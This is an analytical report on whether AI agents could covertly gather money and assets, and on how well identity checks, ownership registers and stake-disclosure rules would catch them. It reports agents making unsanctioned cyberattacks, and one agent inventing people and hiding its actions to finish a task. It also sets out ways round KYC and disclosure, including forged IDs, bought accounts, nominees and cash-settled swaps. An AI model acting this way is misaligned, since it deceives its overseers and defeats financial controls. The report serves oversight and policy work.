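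The behaviour may not be limited to one model. In September, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra, a newer OpenAI model, made unsanctioned attacks of this kind in simulations more often than OpenAI's earlier models did. In July 2026, many OpenAI agents jointly attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances where Anthropic's Mythos, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried attacks* lists the incident among that summer's disclosures.

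Anthropic has looked for similar cases in its own records. It first searched transcripts for signs of internet access, then had Claude review the 9.2 million it flagged. The review found four incidents that the company already knew about and no others as serious. In all four, Claude was told it was in a simulation, but a misconfigured test had connected it to the internet. This is somewhat reassuring, but the company was checking its own work with its own model, and a search for serious security breaches might overlook an agent that was slowly putting money aside.

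### Counting agents' wallets

If agents were accumulating cryptocurrency in large amounts, public blockchains might be expected to show it. Marino and Juels say that the number of agents using cryptocurrency has "exploded", but that isn't evidence that agents are getting richer. Developers testing a payment system may send the same coins back and forth, and a promoter can have agents trade with each other to make a product look popular. The ledger records these transfers the same way it records real purchases. Measuring real trade would require knowing which wallets belong to agents and then finding out what each payment bought.

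AISI has tracked the supply of tools that let agents act, which is easier to measure. It classified more than 1,000 public finance tools for agents into five levels of autonomy, based on what the publishers said the tools could do. Between December 2024 and July 2025, new releases shifted towards the two highest levels, at which an agent can carry out transactions rather than just read or analyse data. The sharpest rise came in the final month. But AISI counted only public listings, which don't show how much money passes through a tool or whether anyone uses it, and it didn't check whether the tools worked as advertised.

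### Which of the three cases the evidence supports

Of the three possibilities for who stands behind an agent, a human principal hiding behind agents best fits the evidence on what agents can do. In AISI's tests, agents were good at routine work such as opening accounts, renting machines and moving cryptocurrency, but weak at passing identity checks and keeping themselves running. A dishonest principal could supply what they lacked, including the starting money, and keep them running when they failed. This evidence doesn't show that anyone has built up hidden wealth this way, but doing so requires a person willing to break the rules and no unusual behaviour from the agent.

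The best evidence of actual behaviour is for agents that exceed an honest principal's instructions. In AISI's well-documented incident, an agent invented people and hid what it had done to finish an assigned task. The mining episode would be closer to covert accumulation if the developers' first account is right. Neither case shows an agent gathering resources and keeping them, but both make it more plausible that an agent told to maximise a portfolio might hide some of how it did so.

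The evidence is weakest for an agent with no principal. Such an agent would have to cover its own costs and survive without help, and the models in AISI's tests did worst at survival. Qu and colleagues point out that today's agents typically depend on a human operator for computing power and tools. That could change quickly, because the test scores rose fast between 2023 and 2025.

By November 2026, no confirmed case of an AI covertly accumulating resources over a sustained period had become public. That is reassuring only to the extent that someone would have noticed such a case. Alibaba's firewall and AISI's security team caught their agents because both organisations owned the machines and monitored the traffic. An agent running on a rented server, with a real company's bank account and a principal who didn't ask questions, would face much less scrutiny, and it would be left to the bank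 to notice.

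## Whether identity checks survive invented identities

A bank's first chance to notice an AI-run account comes when someone opens it. US rules require the bank to form a "reasonable belief" that it knows each customer's true identity, as Arbel and colleagues note. The international standard calls for reliable documents or data from independent sources, according to FATF's *Artificial Intelligence and Deepfakes*. Neither standard requires the bank to be certain. When a customer opens an account online, the bank has to form its belief from a few pictures and some database searches.

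### What each step proves

An applicant usually starts by photographing an identity document. Software then checks whether the layout, lettering and security features look right for that type of document. A pass means the picture resembles a genuine document, but it doesn't prove that a state issued the document or that it belongs to the applicant.

The best independent evidence on this software comes from the Remote Identity Validation Rally, a series of tests that the science arm of the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) ran in 2025 and early 2026. DHS measured how many fakes each product accepted and how many genuine documents or people it rejected. It set one threshold for counting a product as effective and a stricter one as a goal.

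Companies submitted seven document checkers, and five accepted too many fakes to meet the threshold, according to Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective*. One accepted 13.8% of the fakes and rejected only 0.6% of the real documents. Another rejected more than 97% of the real documents and accepted more than 10% of the fakes, so it accepted fakes at a higher rate than real documents. Only one product did reasonably well on both measures. DHS obtained its fakes with help from its own investigators' laboratory, and these fakes may differ from what an image generator would produce.

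The applicant also takes a selfie, which software compares with the portrait on the card. This was the most reliable step in the DHS tests. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field* reported that ten of the 16 face matchers met all the thresholds. For the median product, false matches were 11 times as common when the impostor was demographically similar to the cardholder. Shufti, one of the better performers, says it made 50 false matches in 250,000 such attempts, or one in 5,000. But these rates are for real people trying to use someone else's card, and if a forger invents both the face and the card, the two will match.

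A liveness test checks that a living person is in front of the camera, whoever that person may be. Active tests ask the applicant to do something, while passive ones only analyse the images. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable* reported that only one of 12 passive products met the threshold for stopping attacks, accepting 1.7% of them. Three of the six active products met it, and one stopped every attack but turned away about 6% of real people.

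The DHS rates may overstate how well the products work when the applicant is software. An AI agent has no face, so liveness ought to be its hardest step, but DHS tested attacks that somebody presents to a camera. *From Forgeries to Foundation Models* (Das, C and Ramachandra, 2026), a survey of identity document fraud, distinguishes these from "injection" attacks, in which false images enter the system without passing through a camera. The European Union's cybersecurity agency has observed that deepfake injection attacks are increasing and becoming harder to counter, according to FIDO Alliance's *Battling Deepfakes with Certified Identity Verification*.

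Laboratory certification results are much more encouraging. FIDO Alliance's *FIDO Certified Products* lists a face verification product from iProov that accepted 0.00% of attacks and rejected 0.14% of real users. But the list includes only products that passed, and a bank may be using something else.

The bank can also compare the applicant's name, date of birth and document number with outside records. A match shows that records exist for someone with those details. An entirely made-up person should fail, but a synthetic identity, which combines real and fabricated data, may pass. FATF describes a country where criminals merged details from stolen identity documents with their own, then used these "hybrid" identities to open bank accounts and get past facial recognition. FATF doesn't say how often this works, and the DHS tests didn't cover database checks.

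After an account opens, the bank has to keep checking that the customer behaves as expected. FATF's warning signs include money leaving straight after it arrives, an IP address that doesn't fit the customer's profile, and several customers using the same device. Most of these signs fit a fraudster who moves quickly. An account that slowly builds up savings would show few of them, though a shared device could still expose an operator with many accounts.

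A company account adds another check, on who owns the company, which depends partly on ownership records.

### The test that every model failed

In 2025 AISI tested agents on a simplified version of this process. Its RepliBench task asked them to produce a selfie and a photograph of a matching, fabricated identity card that would fool a basic checker. All seven models failed, and many of their cards were crude drawings. AISI concluded that agents would face significant barriers to ordinary finance without "human enablers".

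AISI didn't expect this to last. Better image generators came out after it ran the tests, and it predicted that scores on the KYC task would improve substantially. Its later results don't show whether they did. The rise in scores that AISI reported in December 2025 covers 11 groups of tasks in four categories: obtaining model weights, obtaining compute, replicating and persisting. Raising money isn't one of them, and AISI gives no separate score for the KYC task.

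The nearest thing to an update is *Synthetic Identity Documents at Scale* (2026), by AI or Not, a company that sells software for detecting AI images. The company tried to get 16 commercial image generators to produce government identity cards. It reports that safety filters failed to stop 69 of 75 attempts, and that five models made convincing cards. It also says that its own detector caught every fake. Human reviewers judged how the cards looked, and AI or Not acknowledges that it left working verification systems out of the study. The audit is therefore very weak evidence that banks would accept the cards, though it is decent evidence that image generators will make them.

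AI or Not also describes a clip that a user of the chatbot Grok posted in April 2026, showing an invented woman holding what looked like a matching identity card. One model had made both the face and the card. AISI had asked its agents for roughly this pairing, but here a person gave the instructions and the clip did not have to pass an identity check.

Vinogradov (2026), in *Can Generative Models Actually Forge Realistic Identity Documents?*, argues that people may be overestimating the danger. Vinogradov tried several public image generators and inspected the results as a document examiner would. The models imitated the general appearance of a card but missed the marks left by official manufacture, such as the grain of iridescent ink or the texture of a particular printing process. The findings rest on one expert's judgement of selected examples, and the paper reports no error rates.

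Das and colleagues did measure error rates, with less comforting results. They gave publicly available AI models synthetic identity cards of a kind the models had not seen before. Even the strongest model accepted more than 25% of the fakes under settings that put security first. Commercial products may do better, but outsiders struggle to check because real identity documents are too sensitive to share freely, as Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *IDSPACE*.

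Both findings could be right. An expert holding a card can see details that blur and compression remove from a phone photograph, which is usually all an online bank gets.

### Bought and borrowed identities

An agent that can't forge a document could buy one. OnlyFake, an underground website, sold fake passports and driving licences for about $15 each. Das and colleagues say the fakes could pass KYC checks on major platforms, and that the site's operator pleaded guilty after selling more than 10,000 documents. The site advertised its use of neural networks, but Vinogradov suspects it mostly filled in ready-made templates. If so, forgers were already serving this market without much help from AI.

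Some sellers offer accounts that have already passed the checks. The security firm Resistant AI found about 100 websites offering roughly 3,000 verified products from more than 200 companies, according to Kapronasia's *Account farms threaten to undermine modern money laundering defenses*. Buyers get the log-in details and the forged papers used to open the account. Resistant AI's researchers bought one and it worked. The firm has a commercial interest in exaggerating the problem, and advertisements don't show how many accounts were sold. Still, because the account worked, some company's checks must have failed, and the buyer didn't have to forge anything.

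Identity checks can work correctly and still miss an agent that uses a real person's identity. If someone opens an account and then lets an agent run it, the ID card is genuine, the face matches, a living person is in front of the camera and the records agree. A better document checker would make no difference, because nothing in the application is false. North Korean remote workers have used other people's real identities in a similar way to get jobs. An agent may not need a willing accomplice. *Personality Self-Replicators*, an essay about agents that could keep themselves running, mentions users who give an agent a credit card number or leave a browser logged in to Google Pay.

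Identity checks are most useful against agents with no principal, because only those agents have to invent, buy or steal an identity. They are also the kind of agent for which there is least evidence. A person hiding behind agents can use a real identity, either their own or a nominee's, and an honest customer whose agent exceeds its instructions has passed the checks properly.

### How many get through

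Suppose that a bank stops 99% of false applicants. That sounds like a good check, and against someone who has one fake passport and fears arrest, it is. But an agent that can apply again at almost no cost needs only to keep going. The formula behind AISI's ten-attempt scores applies here too, with n applications in place of ten attempts:

1 − (1 − p)^n

If p, the chance that one application succeeds, is 1%, the chance of at least one success passes 50% at 69 applications and 99% at 459. An account costs c/p on average, where c is the cost of one application. The table applies this to the 200 bank accounts in the 40-company example, assuming that every owner is invented and every account needs its own successful application. The last column uses OnlyFake's price of $15 a document.

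| False applicants stopped | Chance that at least one of 100 gets through | Applications needed for 200 accounts, on average | Cost of documents at $15 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | Over 99.9% | 2,000 | $30,000 |
| 99% | 63% | 20,000 | $300,000 |
| 99.9% | 10% | 200,000 | $3 million |
| 99.99% | 1% | 2 million | $30 million |

At $15 a document, a stricter check becomes a serious obstacle. But AI or Not says that the better image generators take less than a minute per card and can work in bulk. At that speed, one generator could make 20,000 cards in about two weeks, and the figures in the last column would fall to almost nothing.

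Using several checks helps a great deal if they fail independently. One of the better document checkers in the DHS tests accepted just under 5.7% of fakes, and the best passive liveness product accepted 1.7% of attacks. With independent failures, a false applicant would pass both about once in 1,000 tries. In practice the failures may be correlated, since a bank that buys a weak document checker may also buy a weak liveness test. The operator can also choose among banks, so the weakest bank matters more than the average one.

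The arithmetic is too pessimistic in other ways. It assumes that the bank learns nothing from 99 failures, but a burst of rejected applications is a warning, especially if they share a device. Fakes from the same generator may also have the same flaw, and a detector that spots it would stop all of them. But if the detector misses it, nearly every application would succeed until somebody noticed.

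A bank could make its checks stricter, but it would then reject more honest customers. In a US government study of five verification products with nearly 4,000 volunteers, one product rejected 53.1% of genuine users, according to Biometric Update's *GSA equity test shows selfie biometrics effective*. Banks that want new customers have a reason to avoid rejecting that many.

### Making identities harder to invent

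Governments could issue digital credentials with cryptographic signatures that banks can verify, instead of relying on software to judge pictures. A convincing image of a card would then be useless. Browsers already verify websites this way, through a chain of certificates that ends with an authority they trust. Arbel and colleagues want to extend the method to companies run by AIs, and expect each verification to take 100 to 300 milliseconds. Some identity documents contain chips that work similarly. Das and colleagues say that these chips resist visual forgery, but need special readers, don't suit many remote applications and remain vulnerable to some attacks even when the chip is genuine.

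This would bring p close to zero for forged documents if banks required the credential. If a bank still accepted photographs from people without one, false applicants would claim to have none. A signature also wouldn't reveal that the credential's owner had lent it to someone or left an agent in control of the phone that holds it.

Asking the applicant to appear in person raises c instead. An examiner can feel the card and view it under ultraviolet light, checking for the manufacturing details that Vinogradov found missing from AI images. An agent might find a human to go in its place, but 20,000 branch visits would be much harder to arrange than 20,000 uploads, and anyone who went could later tell the police who had sent them. Das and colleagues warn that examiners vary in skill and that physical inspection doesn't scale to remote customers.

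Authorities could also limit how many accounts one identity may open. Banks would have to share a count, since otherwise people could reach the limit at one bank and open more accounts at another. The limit would also have to be low. In the 40-company example, each owner's company has five accounts, so a limit of five would change nothing, while a limit of two would force the operator to find 100 owners instead of 40. Finding the extra 60 would be a real burden if each had to be a living person with a credential or an appointment at a branch, but not if the operator could invent them.

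## Whether ownership registers reveal who controls a company

A bank can check everyone named in a company's application and still not learn who runs the company. In December 2009 Thai authorities searched a plane in Bangkok and found North Korean arms bound for Iran. A New Zealand shell company, one with no real business of its own, had leased the plane, and no record showed who controlled the company. Findley, Nielson and Sharman describe the case in *Global Shell Games*, a study of how easily criminals can buy such companies. Beneficial ownership rules are supposed to prevent people from hiding their control of a company in this way.

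### Two tests of ownership

Most of these rules combine two tests to identify a company's beneficial owners. The percentage test covers people who own at least a set share of the company, often 25%, directly or through other companies. The control test covers people who direct the company by other means, such as a right to appoint most of the directors or a private agreement that the registered shareholder will follow their orders. Under FATF's international standard, a bank records a senior manager if neither test identifies anyone.

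An invented example shows why the percentage test isn't enough. Ana owns 60% of a holding company and Ben owns the other 40%. The holding company owns 40% of a shipping firm, and six unrelated investors own 10% of the firm each. To find Ana's share of the shipping firm, a bank multiplies the percentages along the chain:

0.60 × 0.40 = 0.24

Ana therefore owns 24%, Ben owns 16%, and nobody reaches 25%. But Ana has a majority in the holding company, so she decides how it casts its 40% of the shipping firm's votes, four times as many as any other shareholder. A control test ought to identify her. Some countries, including the United Kingdom, would also credit her with the holding company's whole 40%.

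Once a bank has the share records, it can apply the percentage test with simple arithmetic. The control test covers far more arrangements, but many of them don't appear in share records, so the bank often depends on honest disclosure.

Each of the 40 companies in the earlier example has a single owner on paper, so the percentage test would produce 40 names. The tests would not reveal the companies' stake in the listed firm whose shares they are buying, because even their combined 8% is far below 25%.

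### Buying a company without giving a name

In 2011 and 2012 Findley, Nielson and Sharman tested whether the firms that set up companies for clients ask who those clients are. They invented 21 consultants and sent 7,466 emails in their names to 3,773 firms in 182 countries. Each email asked what a company would cost and which identity documents the firm would need. They assigned different versions at random so that any difference in the replies would come from the wording. One version came from a consultant in a rich country with little corruption, such as Norway or New Zealand. Others suggested bribery or terrorist financing, or offered extra money for confidentiality.

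Of the firms that replied, 48% didn't ask for proper identification and 22% asked for no identity documents. The table gives results for four versions in the international sample, as percentages of all emails sent.

| Customer in the email | Emails sent | Firms that replied | Asked for certified identification | Asked for no documents | Emails per offer without documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
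| Low-risk consultant | 1,118 | 55% | 18.9% | 8.7% | 11.5 |
| Corruption risk | 429 | 46% | 15.2% | 8.9% | 11.3 |
| Terrorism risk | 425 | 42% | 15.3% | 5.4% | 18.5 |
| Offer of extra money | 381 | 50% | 14.2% | 6.0% | 16.6 |

Customers who looked corrupt got fewer replies, but they could obtain an anonymous company about as easily as a low-risk consultant could. Reminding firms of the rules or the penalties for breaking them did not make them more likely to comply. Firms in tax havens followed the rules more often than firms in rich countries such as the United States and Britain. In a separate US sample, only 10 of 1,722 firms asked for notarised documents. *Anonymous shell companies*, a later peer-reviewed article by Allred, Findley and colleagues, used data from 1,639 firms and also found lower compliance in OECD countries, which are mostly rich.

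The experiment is more than a decade old, and it measured only offers, so a firm that promised by email to set up a company might have asked for a passport later. The researchers think firms rarely used silence to refuse suspicious customers, because most of the silent firms also ignored a harmless follow-up message.

If it takes 12 emails to get one offer without documents, an operator would need about 480 to get 40, or fewer if one firm sold it several companies. A person could send those in a few days, so AI adds little at this stage. AI would help more afterwards, with keeping up the accounts and correspondence of 40 separate businesses.

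The same researchers, Findley, Nielson and Sharman, then tested banks, which should catch the companies that formation firms let through. For *Behavioral Institutionalism* (2021), a conference draft, they legally registered companies in places with very different reputations and asked about 5,000 banks for accounts. They sent 15,563 emails and received 3,532 replies. Under international rules, banks should look harder at riskier customers, and 116 scholars whom the team surveyed expected them to do so. Banks refused more often when a company demanded secrecy or came from a country associated with terrorism, but they did not ask riskier customers for more proof of ownership. The size of the business, from $500,000 to $30 million, made no significant difference either.

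Findley and colleagues attribute this to the standard scripts that staff at large banks follow, which leave little room for judging each customer. An AI-run firm with tidy paperwork would probably get the standard treatment, since it would seem less risky than the companies the researchers created to look suspicious.

The draft also points out that a bank has to establish both who a person is and whether that person really owns the company. A passport proves only identity. Research assistants wrote the emails on behalf of companies they didn't own, so a bank that asked for "your" passport might have received a genuine document from the wrong person.

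### What registers changed

When they wrote up the first experiment, Findley and colleagues knew of only one company registry, in Jersey, that recorded beneficial owners. They doubted that others would follow, because registries mostly filed whatever they received. Britain opened a public register of beneficial owners in 2016, and its early years supported part of their concern. *The Companies We Keep* (2018), an analysis of the register by the campaign group Global Witness, found thousands of owners who were supposedly under two years old and a handful of people who each supposedly controlled hundreds of companies or more. The register had accepted these entries without checking them, but outsiders could find them because it was public.

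Global Witness also reported that new registrations of Scottish limited partnerships, which money launderers had used heavily, had fallen by about 80% from their 2015 peak after the government extended the ownership rules to these partnerships in 2017. This suggests that some people had been registering them for the anonymity. But bad publicity may also have contributed to the fall, and some launderers may have switched to other types of company.

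Evidence from the US housing market is mixed. From 2016, FinCEN ordered title insurers in certain counties to identify the people behind companies that bought expensive homes without a mortgage. Hundtofte and Rantala (2018), in *Anonymous Capital Flows and U.S. Housing Markets*, estimated that such purchases fell by about 70%. Collin, Hollenbach and Szakonyi (2022), in *The Impact of Beneficial Ownership Transparency on Illicit Purchases of U.S. Property*, found no clear effect. One possible explanation is weak enforcement, since buyers who don't expect anyone to check the name they give have little reason to change what they do.

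### The law in late 2026

The United States abandoned a much larger register before anyone could learn how well it worked. Congress passed the Corporate Transparency Act in 2021, and from 2024 nearly 33 million companies had to report their owners to FinCEN, according to CBS News' *Musk said he'd "look into" a corporate disclosure law*. Courts repeatedly suspended and restored the requirement around the January 2025 deadline. US companies had filed about 15 million reports by the time the Treasury exempted them in March 2025, and the August 2026 rule made the exemption permanent. Fewer than 30,000 companies still have to report, according to a lawsuit described in Land Line's *BOI reporting*. They are all foreign, and they can leave out their American owners.

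The Treasury argued that the duty cost small businesses billions of dollars a year and that "indiscriminate collection" would not give the police highly valuable information. Two county prosecutors who sued in November 2026 replied that investigators can't know in advance which companies will matter. Without a register, they say, investigators must subpoena one bank after another to learn who is behind a shell company. The prosecutors' argument applies well to covert accumulation, since none of the 40 companies would attract attention until somebody suspected a link between them. But the Treasury's doubts about the quality of the information also have some force, because a false entry would be of little use.

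The exemption may not last. On October 5, 2026, the Supreme Court declined to review a ruling upholding the Act (Dickinson Wright, *Is The Corporate Transparency Act Making A Comeback?*, 2026). Three weeks later, 20 states and the District of Columbia asked a federal court in Oregon to strike down the exemption and stop FinCEN from deleting the reports. FinCEN plans to finish deleting them by February 2027, according to National Law Review's *States Challenge FinCEN’s Corporate Transparency Act Exemptions*. Sidley's *State Attorneys General Sue to Challenge FinCEN’s Beneficial Ownership Reporting Rule* noted that it was unclear whether the deletion had begun. If the states win after the deletion, FinCEN would have to rebuild the register from almost nothing.

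Banks must still ask US companies about their owners, but less often. In February 2026 FinCEN dropped the requirement that banks identify a company's owners each time it opens another account. A bank now has to do so when the company first becomes a customer, when the bank learns something that casts doubt on the earlier information, or when its own risk procedures call for it (Burlingham, 2026, *FinCEN Issues Exceptive Relief Order On Beneficial Ownership Verification Requirements*). In the 40-company example, a company with all five accounts at one bank might answer the question once instead of five times. Little is lost if the owner hasn't changed, but a clerk would have four fewer chances to notice something odd.

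The European Union has kept its registers but restricted who can look at them. Its rules gave the general public access from 2018, until the EU's highest court ruled in November 2022 that this interfered too much with owners' privacy. Under a directive adopted in 2024, authorities keep full access, while others, including journalists and campaign groups, must have a legitimate interest in preventing financial crime. Member states had until July 2026 to put the access rules into national law. A new regulation, which applies from July 2027, will set a common test for who counts as an owner, based on 25% ownership or control by other means. This arrangement should help investigators who already have a company in mind, but it makes strange patterns like the one Global Witness found in Britain harder for outsiders to find.

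### Companies with nobody behind them

All of these rules assume that there is a human to find. Andres Knobel of the Tax Justice Network, a campaign group, questions this in ACAMS Today's *AI, human accountability and company ownership* (2025). He imagines an agent asked to design the most appealing shoe. To test its design by selling the shoes, the agent impersonates a human to form a company or buys an existing one. Official forms still require a shareholder's name and address, so the agent would have to lie or hire a nominee. Knobel thinks that companies without humans may already exist unnoticed, although he gives no example and calls his article exploratory.

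Shawn Bayern, a law professor, argued in *The Implications of Modern Business-Entity Law for the Regulation of Autonomous Systems* (2015) that an agent might not need to lie. His argument relies on the limited liability company (LLC), an American type of business whose owners, called members, can write most of its rules. In his example, a person sets up an LLC as its only member, adopts an operating agreement under which the company does whatever a piece of software decides, and then leaves. If the LLC survives without members, the software can in effect own property, sign contracts and sue, though no legislature has granted rights to software.

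The argument depends on what happens after the last member leaves. Under a model statute that many states have adopted, an LLC dissolves after 90 consecutive days without members. Bayern reads this as a default that the operating agreement can override. The lawyer Matthew Scherer disputes this reading in *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues* (2019). A court might well agree with Scherer, since legislators who let business partners write flexible agreements probably did not mean to create companies without people. Delaware's statute is stricter, because an LLC there dissolves when it has no members unless a new one joins, usually within 90 days.

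In *Algorithmic Entities* (2018), Lynn LoPucki, another law professor, argues that software could lawfully control most types of company in most countries, not just memberless LLCs, and that companies could move elsewhere if one government tried to stop it. He expects such companies to do best in crime, where having no human to punish is an advantage. Governments, especially in the United States, can't tell who controls the companies they register, so they couldn't tell which ones had no human controller. This last point matters most for detection, and it holds even if Bayern is wrong about the law, because an agent with a cooperative human owner on paper doesn't need a company without members.

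Rules about directors are a partial obstacle to AI control of a company. Delaware requires every director of a corporation to be a natural person, and the United Kingdom requires companies to have at least one director who is. But LLCs don't need a board, and in Delaware an LLC can be managed by another company. Even where a human director is compulsory, that person can approve whatever the software recommends. The requirement still gives a court somebody to hold responsible, which may make people more cautious about lending their names.

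Several US states have tried to rule out AI ownership. Idaho in 2022 and Utah in 2024 passed laws against recognising AI as a legal person. House Bill 469, introduced in Ohio in 2025, would go further by barring AI systems from owning property or financial accounts and from serving as directors, officers or managers. Missouri legislators have proposed a similar bill. These measures would defeat a claim that the software itself owned a fortune, and they would run counter to the proposal by Arbel and colleagues for companies that AIs could run. But an agent that hides behind a company doesn't claim to own anything, because the company is the legal owner, and the bills would still let companies own property.

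Knobel wants governments to suspend online company formation until they can tell real applicants from generated ones. In the meantime, at least one person who lives in the country would have to appear at an official agency, such as a police station, and accept liability. The same check would apply whenever a company changed hands, so that an agent couldn't buy an existing one instead. The requirement would also deal with circular ownership, in which two companies own each other and the chain never leads to a person. An operator could pay people to appear, as with branch visits to open bank accounts, but forming 40 companies would take 40 people or repeated visits by the same person.

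### When the named owner is real

If a person directs the 40 companies through AI agents, the control test already covers that person, because giving orders through software is still control. Honest filings would name the same person 40 times, and anyone who could search the register would see the connection. But honest filings are hard to get, because the person in charge does not want to be found and may pay nominees to act as the 40 owners on paper. Shell networks used to evade sanctions also use paid nominees.

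If an AI agent exceeded an honest owner's instructions, the ownership register would still be accurate, and it would lead an investigator to someone who could cut off the agent's access. But the entry would give the investigator no reason to look, because it would be identical to the entry for a company whose owner makes every decision personally.

The control test fails if nobody directs the agent. Suppose a company's owner has died and its agent keeps trading. The register would show the dead owner's name until somebody corrected it, and the agent would have no obvious reason to. A bank that reviewed the account might discover the death, and would then have to find out who inherited the company. The heir would legally own the company, perhaps without having heard of it, and could shut it down. If there was no heir, the bank could record a senior manager instead, who might be a director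 the agent had hired to sign documents.

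## Stake disclosure and the use of cash-settled swaps to stay below it

Ownership registers mostly cover people who hold a quarter of a company or more. In a large listed company, an investor with much less can prepare a takeover or press the board to change its plans, so stake disclosure starts at a lower threshold. The United States has required big buyers to disclose their stakes since the Williams Act of 1968. Bidders had begun making takeover offers directly to shareholders, and Congress worried that shareholders were deciding whether to sell without knowing enough about the buyer.

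### Who has to file, and when

Beneficial owners must report their stakes at 5%, and the SEC defines beneficial ownership broadly. The power to vote or sell the shares can come "through any contract, arrangement, understanding, relationship, or otherwise", so someone who gives orders to a nominee counts. Rule 13d-3(b) also treats investors as beneficial owners if they use a contract or other device to avoid that status as part of a plan to escape reporting.

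In the full filing, Schedule 13D, the buyer must state its identity, background and citizenship, where the money came from, and why it wants the shares. An AI-run company could answer most of this truthfully but struggle to state its purpose, particularly if its owner has never asked the agent why it is buying. Investors who don't want to influence control can usually file a shorter form, Schedule 13G.

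From 1968, buyers had ten calendar days to file a Schedule 13D. The SEC cut the deadline to five business days in 2023, after proposing five calendar days, according to JD Supra's *SEC Amends Deadlines and Other Rules for Reporting Beneficial Ownership*. In *SEC Adopts Schedule 13D/G Amendments That Are Far Less Helpful to Investors*, the law firm Paul, Weiss estimated that the change brings disclosure forward by one to three days, and complained that activist investors could still spend up to a week building a stake in private. Passive investors now have five business days for their first filing, according to Alston & Bird (2023). They must also report material changes within 45 days of the end of a quarter. Before the amendments, they reported such changes once a year, according to Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *SEC Adopts Final Rules to Amend Beneficial Ownership Reporting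 Rules* (2023).

Another law firm, Thompson Coburn, expected in *Final Rules Issued Amending SEC Schedules 13D and 13G Beneficial Ownership Reporting* (2023) that the shorter deadline would make little difference to the system as a whole. That was only a forecast, but the cases below suggest that the deadline matters much less than which positions investors have to count.

### How a swap stands in for the shares

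In a cash-settled swap on shares, an investor and a dealer, usually a bank, agree to exchange payments as if the investor had borrowed money from the bank and bought the shares. Over one period the investor receives

N × (P₁ − P₀) + D − r × N × P₀

where N is the number of shares, P₀ and P₁ are the prices at the start and end, D is the dividends on those shares and r is the interest rate for the period. If the result is negative, the investor pays the bank.

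In an invented example, a swap covers 100,000 shares at $50, dividends total $100,000 and the interest rate is 5%. If the price rises to $60, the investor receives $1 million for the rise and $100,000 for the dividends, and pays $250,000 in interest, which leaves $850,000. If the price falls to $40, the investor owes $1.15 million. Someone who borrowed $5 million at 5% to buy the shares would gain or lose the same amounts, but would also have 100,000 votes.

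The bank doesn't want to bet against the share price, so it normally buys 100,000 shares. It then earns on the shares whatever it owes on the swap, and it keeps the interest. The contract doesn't require this purchase, and the bank can vote the shares. The investor has no right to vote them or take delivery, so on a narrow reading the investor owns nothing that the 5% rule covers.

### Porsche and Schaeffler

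Porsche's pursuit of Volkswagen in 2008 showed how large a hidden position could become. Porsche had said publicly that it wanted more than half of Volkswagen. In September, Porsche SE's *Porsche increases its VW Stake to 35.14 per cent* (2008) announced that the company held 35.14% of the votes. Six weeks later, Porsche SE's *Porsche heads for domination agreement* (2008) disclosed 42.6% in shares and a further 31.5% in cash-settled options, 74.1% in total. Like swaps, these options paid out in cash and carried no right to the shares, so they didn't trigger disclosure. The increase in Porsche's shares didn't cross a reporting threshold either, because German law had thresholds at 30% and 50% but none in between.

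Many investors had sold borrowed Volkswagen shares in the hope of buying them back more cheaply, and they now rushed to find some. The price rose from €210.52 to €1,005.01 within days, according to *German regulator investigates Volkswagen shares manipulation*, a report on Risk.net. BaFin, the German financial regulator, said that it had no power to impose stricter disclosure. Porsche had disclosed too little for those investors to judge how few shares were left to buy, and it chose when to disclose more.

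Schaeffler, a bearings maker, used the same gap in the law to approach Continental, a much larger tyre and car parts company. When it announced its bid in July 2008, Schaeffler said it held 2.97% of the shares and had the right to buy another 4.95%. It also had swaps over about 28%, which it said "do not have to be disclosed" because they settled in cash. Together, the three positions covered about 36% of the shares.

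Each part of the stake fell outside the disclosure rules for a different reason, as the government explained to parliament in *Meldepflichten bei Veränderung von Beteiligungsverhältnissen* (Deutscher Bundestag, 2008). Investors had to report shares from 3% and options from 5%, but did not have to add the two together. They did not have to report swaps at all, because swaps gave no right to obtain shares. BaFin investigated and found no breach. *Hidden Ownership in Europe* (Zetzsche, 2009) examines that decision as a case study.

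Germany had already passed a law that would make investors add shares and options together. The government calculated that if the law had been in force, Schaeffler would have crossed 5% on July 2 and the public would have known by July 11, four days before Schaeffler announced its bid on July 15. The market would have learned of a stake of about 8%, but the 28% in swaps would have stayed hidden. Legislators had weighed the paperwork against the value of the information and decided not to count swaps. Schaeffler ended up with 49.9% of Continental's votes, although at one point during the takeover it held up to 90% of the shares, according to Tyrepress' *Schaeffler Concludes Takeover of Continental AG* (2009).

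### TCI and the railway

The best record of how such a position grows is Kaplan's *Court Opinion* (2008), the ruling of a federal trial judge in New York. In 2006 The Children's Investment Fund (TCI), a London hedge fund, decided that CSX, a large American railway company, was badly run and would be worth more under different policies. The ruling sets out TCI's exposure to CSX almost week by week.

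| Date | TCI's exposure to CSX | How TCI held it |
|---|---|---|
| End of October 2006 | 1.7% | Swaps |
| Mid-November 2006 | 2.7% | Swaps |
| End of December 2006 | 8.8% | Swaps |
| January 22, 2007 | 10.5% | Swaps |
| February 15, 2007 | 13.6% | Swaps |
| April 18, 2007 | 15.1% | Swaps, and shares worth about 4% |

TCI did not file a Schedule 13D until December 19, 2007, about a year after its swaps had passed 5%. It filed jointly with 3G, another hedge fund, which held 4.1% in shares and 0.8% in swaps.

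The banks that sold TCI its swaps hedged them by buying almost one CSX share for each share the swaps covered, usually on the same day. TCI had divided its swaps among eight banks so that none would need to hold more than 5% of CSX and report it. Judge Lewis Kaplan saw this as proof that TCI knew the banks would buy shares, since their holdings would not have mattered otherwise. When TCI ended a swap, the bank sold a matching number of shares, so TCI could cause the banks to buy and sell CSX shares without owning them itself.

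Control of the votes was less clear. Some banks refused to vote the shares they held as hedges, others decided for themselves how to vote, and a bank that wanted more business had a reason to please its client. Kaplan noted that, whatever the banks did, the hedging took shares away from investors who might have voted for the management. In autumn 2007 TCI moved most of its swaps to Deutsche Bank and Citigroup, partly in the hope that they would vote its way. Kaplan thought it was a close question whether Deutsche Bank had an understanding with TCI, and did not decide it.

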